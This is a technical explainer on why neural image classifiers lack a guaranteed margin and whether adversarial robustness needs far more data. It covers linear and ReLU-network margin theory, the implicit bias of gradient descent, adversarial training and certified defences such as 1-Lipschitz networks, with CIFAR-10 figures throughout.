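# Why neural networks have no guaranteed margin, and whether removing adversarial vulnerability needs exponentially much data

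## What a margin is and what it means to need exponentially much data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, although its true class has not changed. For example, a neural network that correctly recognises a horse in a photograph can be made to output "ship" by changing the pixels in a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Networks trained in the ordinary way have adversarial examples close to nearly every input they classify correctly, and after more than a decade of work nobody can remove them all, even for very small pictures. One proposed reason is that a classifier without this weakness needs far more training data, perhaps exponentially more.

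Two groups described the weakness in 2013. One of them, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, studied it as a computer security problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017). They attacked classifiers, including small neural networks, that separate harmless PDF files from malicious ones. The attack followed the slope of the classifier's score downhill while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample. Earlier attacks had covered only linear classifiers and those that enclose one class in a convex region.

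In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They set no fixed size for the change to an image, and searched for the smallest one that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every sample on all the networks they studied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

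### Measuring a small change

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives a list of 3,072 numbers. The length of this list, d, is called the input dimension. A perturbation is another list of d numbers that an attacker adds to it.

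Researchers commonly measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, no matter how many others change by the same amount. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use, and it means little unless the norm is also given. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ radius of 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 coordinates by this maximum has an L2 length of about 1.74, roughly 3.5 times the L2 radius of 0.5 that is also in common use.

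The word "margin" has two meanings in this literature. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier assigns to another class. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to find this distance when they searched for the smallest change. The score margin is the gap between the network's output for the right class and its highest output for any other class. An input can have a large score margin but a tiny input margin.

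### A linear classifier on 3,072 pixels

The simplest classifier already shows how this happens, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

With only two classes, the sign of a single score gives the predicted class. The score's absolute value can serve as the score margin when the input is correctly classified.

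Suppose that every weight is either +1 or −1, and that an attacker with an L∞ radius of 8/255 wants to reduce a positive score. The attacker lowers each pixel value whose weight is +1 by 8/255 and raises each one whose weight is −1 by the same amount. Each change reduces the score by 8/255, so all 3,072 together reduce it by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. This calculation ignores the fact that pixel values near the end of the scale may not be able to move the full 8/255.

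If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each pixel's change, and the size stays the same, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect (one standard deviation) is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. The chosen pattern therefore changes the score about 55 times as much as a typical random one, although both move each pixel by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, if n weights have an average magnitude m, the chosen perturbation moves the score by εmn. This effect grows in proportion to n, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

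Both input margins follow from the same reasoning. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. If no coordinate may move by more than r, the largest possible change is r times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁. If instead the straight-line length may not exceed r, the most effective direction is along the weight vector itself, and the largest possible change is r times its L2 norm, ‖w‖₂. The attacker reaches the boundary when the change equals the score. Hence:

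- L∞ input margin = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁
- L2 input margin = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

For weights of ±1, the L1 norm is 3,072 and the L2 norm is about 55.4. An input with a score of 50 looks very safe against random noise, since its score is almost 29 times the typical random shift. Its L2 input margin is about 0.90. But its L∞ input margin is only 50/3,072, or roughly 4/255, which is half the attacker's limit of 8/255. To withstand every perturbation within that limit, the input would need a score above 96.

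Multiplying all the weights and the constant b by ten would leave the boundary where it was and turn the score of 50 into 500. It would also multiply both norms by ten, so neither distance would change.

Trained weights behave much the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they perturbed the images using the chosen sign pattern, with an L∞ radius of 0.25, it misclassified 99%.

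A deep network has no such exact formula because the slope of its score varies with the input, but an upper limit on the slope still guarantees a minimum margin. A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If L applies to the network's full output vector, with changes measured in L2, the gap between any two outputs can change by at most √2·L per unit, so the L2 input margin is at least the score margin divided by √2·L. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) mainly uses networks designed to keep L at 1, so dividing the score margin by √2 gives a guaranteed distance.

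### Robust accuracy and the gap on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within ε. In terms of margins, these inputs are on the correct side of the boundary and more than ε away from it. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and measure the share of inputs still classified correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes that this share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed.

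That happens in practice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attack, scores its entries with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. One entry kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a further attack lowered it to 73.10%.

Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on the same quantity. It is the share of test inputs for which a proof, such as the Lipschitz argument above, shows that the classifier is correct everywhere within ε. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be close. RobustBench lists a network with 32.24% by proof and 32.64% under attack, so the true value lies in that narrow range. But making the network certifiable greatly reduced its accuracy on unaltered images, which is only 44.73%.

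The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 99.50% of unaltered test images correctly. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench at an L∞ radius of 8/255 is 73.71%. The network with that score comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026.

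An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. The leaders differ from it mostly in their use of adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs chosen at each step to raise the current network's loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce).

Some of the remaining shortfall comes from the test. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that around 10% of the images AutoAttack produced against their best network no longer matched their original label. These images are not adversarial examples under the definition above, because their true class has changed. A realistic ceiling is therefore about 90%, and the best network is still about 16 points below that.

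### Counting the examples a learner needs

If lack of data explains the shortfall, it should disappear at some number of training examples, n. In learning theory, this n is the sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated probability. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, give the version for robust learning, which differs from the ordinary one in that an input counts as an error if any allowed perturbation of it leads to a wrong answer.

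Under their definition, sample complexity is the smallest n at which some learning method succeeds, so a proof that n must be large applies to every possible method, including those not yet invented. The method must also succeed for every distribution the data might come from. A single distribution constructed for the purpose can therefore make the sample complexity enormous, even if learning from photographs takes much less data. Other results concern a particular distribution or family of distributions, so they are more informative about that case but less informative about others.

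The answer also depends on how flexible the family of candidate classifiers is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, V, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points that are not on one line in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen, so V is 3. Linear classifiers on d coordinates have V = d + 1, which is 3,073 for CIFAR-10. In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed for a given error grows roughly in proportion to V.

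"Exponentially much data" means that each additional unit of some quantity multiplies the required number of examples by a fixed factor. Four different quantities appear in this debate, and the claims about them differ so much that this report names the quantity whenever it uses "exponential" from here on. The table uses a factor of two as an illustration for the first three quantities. For the fourth, it uses a measured rate of about five percentage points per doubling of the data.

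| Exponential in | Value for CIFAR-10 | Examples implied |
|---|---|---|
| input dimension, d | 3,072 | 2^3,072, a number with 925 digits |
| intrinsic dimension, k | about 20, by one estimate | 2^20, about one million |
| VC dimension, V | 3,073 for linear classifiers | 2^3,073, a number with 926 digits |
| accuracy gained | 30 points, for example | 64 times the present number |

In the first and most drastic sense, every learning method needs a number of examples exponential in the input dimension to learn a robust classifier. Prach and Lampert prove that this is true of some classification problems, even though an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists. If CIFAR-10 were such a problem, nobody could collect enough data to learn a robust classifier for it.

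The intrinsic dimension, k, is the number of directions in which the data really vary. Most lists of 3,072 numbers look like static when displayed as images, and photographs occupy a very thin part of the space. Salvatore and colleagues put the dimension of the pictures in a single CIFAR-10 class at about 10 by one method and about 20 by another, and the second method tends to underestimate when there are few samples. It could be feasible to collect a number of examples exponential in k, but this depends heavily on the factor by which the number grows with each dimension. With a factor of ten instead of two, 20 dimensions require 10^20 examples.

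Montasser and colleagues prove that a number of examples sometimes exponential in the VC dimension, V, is enough for robust learning, but their proof does not show that so many are necessary. In a later thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Montasser asks whether the dependence on V could be made linear.

The last sense comes from experiments. Prach and Lampert trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10 of different sizes and found that certified robust accuracy rose by about five points with each doubling of the data. At that rate, gaining 30 points takes six doublings, or 64 times as much data. The input dimension is fixed in these experiments, and the result describes particular training methods, whereas a lower bound on sample complexity would cover all of them. The growth is also limited because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Such a data requirement may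 be very hard to meet, but it is far smaller than a number with 925 digits.

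## Why ordinary training does not put a margin around the data

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss on the training examples. Most classifiers use a loss called cross-entropy, which for two classes is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the score margin at a training example, which is negative if the network gets the example wrong. A score margin of 10 gives a loss of about 0.000045, and a larger one gives a smaller loss. Because the loss depends only on s, two networks with the same scores at the training examples have the same loss, even if one network's boundary is far from the examples and the other's is very close.

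A large score margin does guarantee some distance, but only after division by the Lipschitz constant. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the score margin itself, the √2 of the earlier formula is not needed:

input margin ≥ s / L

Training increases s, but the loss puts no limit on L.

Suppose there are only two training examples, (1, 0.01) in one class and (−1, −0.01) in the other. Both of the following linear classifiers get them right, with identical scores.

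| Classifier | Score margin | Loss | L | L2 input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 10x₁ | 10 | 0.000045 | 10 | 1 |
| f(x) = 1,000x₂ | 10 | 0.000045 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

One boundary is a hundred times closer to the examples than the other, but the two classifiers have the same loss. Multiplying either classifier's weights by ten would reduce its loss to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ without moving its boundary.

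Measurements on real networks fit this picture. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a convolutional network on each. The median accuracy was 99.70% on training images and 95.80% on test images. A gradient-based attack found perturbations that changed the prediction for a median of 91.88% of the training images and 89.96% of the test images. The boundary is therefore about as near to the images used in training as to new ones, which makes the vulnerability hard to blame on a lack of examples.

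Random noise rarely reveals adversarial vulnerability. For each vulnerable image, Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as long (in L2) as the smallest successful attack. These changed the prediction for only 2.57% of the vulnerable test images. Training with random noise barely reduced the vulnerability and substantially lowered accuracy.

### Gradient descent and the largest margin

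The argument so far has not considered which of the many classifiers with almost the same loss the training algorithm reaches. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency to reach particular classifiers its implicit bias. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a linear classifier, each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. In the two-example problem above, weights that start at zero therefore stay in the proportion 1 to 0.01, which gives almost exactly the wide-margin classifier. So gradient descent might produce a wide margin even though the loss does not require one.

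Ordinary training does put a margin around the data when the classifier is linear and can separate the data perfectly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, in this case, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The limit does not depend on the starting weights, or on the step size as long as it is small enough.

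The exponential in the loss causes this. Once all the examples are on the right side of the boundary, the weights keep growing and the score margins grow with them. Each example's influence on the next step is roughly proportional to e^(−s), where s is its score margin, so an example with a score margin of 20 has about 22,000 times less influence than one with a score margin of 10. Eventually only the examples nearest to the boundary matter, and the boundary shifts until it is as far from them as possible.

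The process is extremely slow. After t steps the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. Squaring t doubles ln t, so the gap at step one thousand is not halved until step one million, and not halved again until step one trillion. The loss falls by a factor of a thousand during the first halving, so someone watching the loss would have stopped training long before then.

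Soudry and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The training error reached zero by epoch 2,000. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the error on separate validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the validation loss more than doubled. This is consistent with a margin that keeps improving, but they measured accuracy on ordinary images, not the distance to the boundary.

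Even for linear classifiers, the theorem promises less than robustness requires:

- It concerns distances from the training examples, so a new input can still lie close to the boundary.
- The distance is in L2. The L∞ input margin depends on the L1 norm of the weights, and a different algorithm, which changes one weight at a time, is the one that maximises it.
- Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each weight, did not converge to the maximum-margin separator in Soudry and colleagues' experiment.

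Maximizing the margin is also a flawed goal, because the maximum-margin separator is best only for the nearest examples. Suppose one class has 99 examples at (10, 0) and a single unusual one at (0, 1), and the other class is its mirror image through the origin. A boundary whose perpendicular is tilted 30 degrees from the first axis is 8.66 away from each of the 99 ordinary examples and 0.5 away from the unusual one. The maximum-margin separator's perpendicular is tilted about 84 degrees, which puts the boundary 0.995 away from every example. This almost doubles the smallest distance but brings 99% of the examples much closer to the boundary. Against an attacker with an L2 radius of 2, the first boundary protects 99% of the examples and the maximum-margin separator protects none.

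Wu and Yu, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found this pattern in practice. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and the minimum margin rose during training while the average margin fell. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. For the two deep networks, they could only approximate the margins by dividing score gaps by local estimates of L. Robust accuracy can therefore fall as most inputs move closer to the boundary, even when gradient descent behaves as Soudry and colleagues proved.

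### What deep networks maximise

In a linear classifier, the L2 norm of the weights is also the slope of the score, so dividing the score by it gives the distance to the decision boundary. In a deep network, the weight norm and the slope are different quantities.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to a broad class of deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number c multiplies its output by c^p, where p is typically the number of layers. Many networks built from ReLU neurons have this property once their bias terms are removed. (A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually plus a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.) Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as

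normalised margin = smallest score margin on the training data / ‖θ‖^p

where θ is the list of all the network's weights and ‖θ‖ is its L2 norm. They prove that once the training loss is low enough, a slightly smoothed version of this quantity never decreases. In the limit, the direction of the weights satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for making the normalised margin as large as possible. These are the conditions that an optimum must meet, but a point can meet them without being an optimum.

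The denominator of the normalised margin measures how large the weights are. The slope of the score at a given input also depends on which neurons are active there and on how the weights of successive layers line up. A network can therefore increase its normalised margin without moving its boundary away from the data.

Lyu and Li tested how closely the two quantities are related by training a convolutional network on MNIST for an unusually long time.

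| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000565 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The longer-trained networks resisted L2 attacks better, on both training and test images, so the objection has some empirical support. But between epochs 935 and 10,000 the normalised margin grew by a factor of more than 2.5, while robustness improved only slightly, and at some perturbation radii not at all. Lyu and Li suggest that L was changing at the same time. Reaching these losses also required a special schedule of increasing step sizes and a way of handling numbers too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. With a constant step size, the normalised margin after 10,000 epochs was only about 0.00018.

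### Two networks that classify the same data

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) describes data for which maximising the normalised margin leads to a fragile network, even though a robust one exists.

Their simplest example has d training inputs in d dimensions. Input i is √d in coordinate i and zero everywhere else, so the inputs are orthogonal and any two are √(2d) apart. The first half belong to the positive class and the second half to the negative class. Two networks can be built with one ReLU neuron per training input, pointing in the direction of that input. In both networks, a neuron's output weight is +1 if its training input belongs to the positive class and −1 otherwise.

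In the first network, each neuron has the weight vector 2x_j/d and a bias of −1. It receives 2 − 1 = 1 at its own training input and −1 at every other training input, where it outputs 0. In the second network, each neuron has the weight vector x_j/d and no bias, so it receives 1 at its own training input and 0 at all the others. Both networks therefore output the correct label, +1 or −1, at every training input. The table uses the dimension of CIFAR-10, d = 3,072.

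| | Bias of −1 | No bias |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin at each training input | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 6,148 | 3,073 |
| What a neuron receives at other neurons' inputs | −1 | 0 |
| L2 perturbation | below 27.7 cannot change the class | 2.83 is enough to change it |

The second network has the same score margins with smaller weights, so its normalised margin is larger. But all its neurons are on the verge of becoming active. An attacker who starts from a positive input can add 4/√d to each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to the negative class. Each of the corresponding neurons then outputs only 4/d, but together they contribute (d/2) × (4/d) = 2 to the negative side, and the network's output falls from +1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2, or about 2.83, whatever the dimension. In the first network, the same perturbation activates none of the negative neurons,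 because no coordinate has moved far enough to overcome the bias of −1. The shortest perturbation that could activate one has length √d/2.

This resembles the linear classifier of the previous section, where many small changes added up to a large change in the score. The negative bias stops small changes from adding up in this way, but biases count towards the size of the weights, so the normalised margin is larger for a network without them.

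The general theorem does not depend on this neat arrangement. It covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, using the logistic loss (the two-class cross-entropy above) or a similar exponential one. The assumptions on the data are as follows:

- Every input has length √d.
- Each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data.
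- The inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, the number of examples n may be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

For inputs exactly at right angles to each other in 3,072 dimensions, the last condition allows at most 1,024 training examples. The worked example uses 3,072, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it still shows the mechanism.

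Under these assumptions, Vardi and colleagues prove that there is a network at least n neurons wide for which changing the class of any training input takes an L2 perturbation of order √d. No network can do better than this order, because the inputs are no further apart than that. They also prove that if gradient flow reaches a network that classifies all the training data correctly, any network it then converges to changes its answer under a perturbation of order √(d/n). If n is proportional to d, this smaller perturbation does not grow with the dimension, while the one for the robust network does.

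The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which require each neuron's weight vector to be a combination of the training inputs. It then shows that every training input has a score margin of exactly 1, so changing the score by more than 1 flips the classification. To flip a positive input, the perturbation subtracts a small multiple of every positive training input and adds the same multiple of every negative one. The contribution of the positive neurons cannot grow, and the combined contribution of the negative neurons grows by at least 2, so the score falls from 1 to −1 or lower. The same vector flips every positive training input, and its reverse flips every negative one. Since the vector depends only on the data, it also works against any other two-layer network to which gradient flow might converge. Researchers had already observed perturbations that fool one network on many images and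 perturbations that fool many networks.

Experiments also found this fragility in cases the theorem doesn't cover. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000 and as many as d^1.5 examples. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predicted class of every example at or near the smallest score margin, which included at least 92% of the data. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons had almost no effect.

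However, the labels in these experiments were random, so the networks could not learn anything that would carry over to new inputs. Training also continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The results show that gradient descent does not always find a good input margin when one exists, but they are weaker evidence about photographs and ordinary training times.

### Clustered data, where more examples do not help

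Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed the most artificial feature of this result by studying data with a pattern to learn. Their data form clusters, and all the points in a cluster share a class. Each point is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise. The centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other.

With ln² d times as many training examples as clusters, a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow to a low enough loss converges to one that classifies almost all new points correctly. A robust network also exists, with one neuron per cluster and a negative bias, as in the worked example. Changing its answer at a typical new point takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d / number of clusters) changes the trained network's answer. Again,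 the same direction works for nearly every point, and the result holds for any network width.

Frei and colleagues explain this by comparing the trained network to a linear classifier that adds up the centres of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones. This classifier is accurate, but moving an input towards any of the centres changes its score, so an attacker can combine small movements towards all of them. The trained network is not linear, but it has the same sensitivity. The robust network, by contrast, responds near a given point only to movement along the direction of that point's cluster.

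This result suggests that the missing margin does not come from a lack of data. If the noise is small enough for the clusters to be compact, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the class of the closest training example, is accurate and robust using the same training set, and its answers change only under perturbations of order √d. The examples therefore contain enough information for robust classification, but gradient flow on a ReLU network does not produce a robust classifier from them. Collecting more examples does not help either, because the theorem still applies when their number grows as any fixed power of d. Frei and colleagues' proof does require an upper limit on the number of examples, but that limit is larger than any fixed power of d.

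The assumptions are hard to meet at the size of real images, though. Even with centres exactly at right angles and a noise level of 1/√d per coordinate, the stated condition allows at most nine clusters when d is 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. Theorems of this kind describe what happens as the dimension grows without limit, and because of their constants they mostly do not apply to CIFAR-10.

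### A different activation function

If the fragility comes from many weakly active neurons adding up, a network that suppresses weak activity might avoid it. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replaced the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, which suppresses weak activity, and analysed training on clustered data. The neurons then tend to line up with the centres of individual clusters, and the classifier withstands attacks whose radius does not shrink as the number of clusters grows. In their experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with the polynomial ReLU were also much more robust than those with ordinary ReLUs.

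Squaring the neuron outputs in the worked example shows how such a change can help. In the network without biases, each neuron still outputs 1 at its own training input, since 1² = 1. But under the attack described above, each negative neuron outputs (4/d)² instead of 4/d. The d/2 negative neurons together contribute 8/d, or about 0.003 for d = 3,072, instead of 2, so the attack fails. The nearest point at which the squared network's output reaches zero is √(d/2), or about 39, from each training input. That is half the distance between two inputs of opposite classes, so no classifier could keep a larger distance from every training input to its decision boundary.

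Training by gradient descent can therefore produce either fragile or robust networks, depending on the combination of data, network and training algorithm. Min and Vidal studied shallow networks, so their results do not show that a new activation function alone would make a deep network robust on CIFAR-10.

A guarantee about where training eventually leads may also have little practical value if training takes too long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, point out that Min and Vidal's guarantees, including those in a 2025 follow-up, concern gradient flow and do not cover the number of steps needed. They studied the smallest case they could find, with two ReLU neurons and two training examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0, which gives an input margin of 1. Gradient descent converges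 to this boundary, but for almost all starting weights that classify both examples correctly, the remaining gap after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, as in Soudry and colleagues' linear case.

Of 10,000 gradient descent runs from random starting weights, 2,368 reached a small loss. The distance of the boundary from 0 is a fraction. Its numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting weights, while its denominator grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps. In about a tenth of the successful runs, the numerator settles at 1 or more. With a numerator of 1, a margin of 0.99 requires a denominator of 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

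Smorodinsky and colleagues conclude that convergence is prohibitively slow and argue that larger networks are unlikely to do better. However, the slow rate is not a very convincing explanation of adversarial examples. With the same numerator, a margin of 0.9 requires a denominator of only 10, which gradient descent reaches within a few hundred thousand steps. Only the last few per cent of the margin are out of reach in this example. Real networks have boundaries so close to the data that they must be missing far more than that.

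### Before training begins

The boundary of a typical network is close to its inputs even when the weights are still random. For a linear classifier in d dimensions, a random weight vector w has only about 1/√d of its length along any particular input x, so the score w·x is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Dividing by the slope ‖w‖ gives an L2 input margin of about ‖x‖/√d. A CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 has a length of about 28, so its typical distance from a random linear boundary is about 0.5, which is also the L2 attack radius in common use.

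*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that the same scaling holds for deep networks with random Gaussian weights. For any given input x, a step of order ‖x‖/√d along the gradient of the output very likely reverses the output's sign. The proof requires a fixed number of layers with widths that do not differ too much.

The proof shows that the slope of such a network hardly changes within a fairly large region around the input. Within that region, the network behaves almost like a random linear function, so the calculation above applies. The constants in the theorem grow exponentially with the number of layers. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because a random network that is deep enough computes almost the same output for every input and has no boundary nearby.

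Training thus starts with a boundary close to most inputs, and cross-entropy contains no term to push it away. This does not prove that the final boundary is close for the same reason. Vardi and colleagues object that properties of random networks may disappear after training, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear around their inputs. A nearly linear score is dangerous only when its slope is steep compared with its value. Bartlett and colleagues cite a method by Qin, Martens and others that trains networks to resist attacks while keeping them almost linear near the data.

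## Enforcing a margin on the training data

Cross-entropy does not measure an input's distance from the decision boundary, but researchers can change the loss, the network or the way it makes predictions to take that distance into account. The three main methods are adversarial training, 1-Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing. Training can produce a wide margin around nearly every training image, but much of that margin does not carry over to new images.

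### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the loss at each training example with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation radius ε. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training examples (x, y), of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Each training step has two parts:

1. The inner attack keeps the weights fixed and searches for a harmful perturbation. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves the image a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back if it has gone beyond the radius. It usually repeats this several times.
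2. The outer update keeps the perturbed image fixed, with its original label, and changes the weights by one gradient step that lowers the loss there.

For a linear classifier, the inner attack has an exact solution. The worst L2 perturbation lowers the score margin s by ε‖w‖, so the loss becomes ln(1 + e^(−(s − ε‖w‖))). The previous section compared two classifiers, 10x₁ and 1,000x₂, which had the same loss because both had a score margin of 10. With an attack radius of ε = 0.5, the worst-case score margin of 10x₁ is 10 − 5 = 5, and its loss is 0.0067. For 1,000x₂, the margin is 10 − 500 = −490, and the loss is 490. Training now strongly favours the classifier with the wide input margin. Multiplying the weights of 1,000x₂ by ten no longer helps, because it makes the loss ten times larger.

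In a deep network, the attack used in adversarial training may miss the worst perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It does not guarantee robustness.

### Exponentially many rounds, with two examples

The choice of update rule matters even for linear classifiers. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019) studied linearly separable data with an L2 margin of γ and an attacker whose radius ε is smaller than γ.

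In one version of the procedure, each round adds the newly perturbed examples to a collection, and the learner then picks any linear classifier that classifies the whole collection correctly. Charles and colleagues prove that reaching a given margin this way can take a number of rounds exponential in the input dimension, d. High-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The learner may happen to pick small-margin classifiers from these directions one after another, because a perturbation that fools one of them hardly affects the rest.

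If each round instead takes a gradient step on the perturbed examples, the number of rounds needed for a margin of ε is only polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). The proof is short for a variant of the perceptron, an old algorithm that changes its weights only when it finds a mistake. Suppose that every input has length at most 1. Whenever an attack succeeds, the algorithm adds the perturbed input to the weights, with its sign reversed if it belongs to the negative class. Each update increases the weights' component along the best separator by at least γ − ε, so after T updates this component is at least T(γ − ε). The squared length of the weight vector grows by at most (1 + ε)² per update, so its length is at most (1 + ε)√T. A component cannot be longer than the whole vector, and hence

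T ≤ ((1 + ε) / (γ − ε))²

With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the algorithm stops after at most 196 updates, whatever the dimension. Gradient descent without attacks can need a number of steps exponential in 1/(γ − ε) to guarantee the same margin, which is consistent with the very slow convergence described in the previous section.

All of these results concern the number of training rounds. The exponential case has only two original training examples, one in each class, so it doesn't support the claim that robustness needs exponentially much data. It is also a worst case over the learner's choices, while adversarial training in practice takes gradient steps.

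### 1-Lipschitz networks

A 1-Lipschitz network is designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so keeping each layer's constant at or below 1 is enough. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has a constant equal to the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Dividing the matrix by this value brings the constant down to 1. Many recent designs use orthogonal matrices, which never change a vector's length.

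Moving the input by a distance ε then moves the list of class scores by at most ε. The most harmful movement of length ε lowers the right class's score by ε/√2 and raises a rival's by the same amount, which shrinks the gap between them by √2·ε. If the score margin is larger than √2·ε, no perturbation within ε can change the predicted class. At an L2 radius of 36/255, the usual choice for these networks on CIFAR-10, the margin must exceed about 0.2. Checking this takes a single run of the network.

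Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a score margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a score margin of only 0.34, which gives it a certified radius of about 0.24.

Limiting the slope is not enough to produce a useful margin, because a 1-Lipschitz network can still have scores so close together that its certified radii are almost zero. Training therefore usually subtracts an offset from the right class's score before computing the loss, so the network must score the right class clearly above the others.

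The guarantee also depends on correct software. A common method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping too early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues report that researchers found exploitable errors in the reference code of one method. The code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

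### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common answer. It puts no limit on the network's slope. Training with random noise barely helped in the experiments by Sutton and colleagues, but smoothing also uses noise at prediction time, and the vote makes a guarantee possible.

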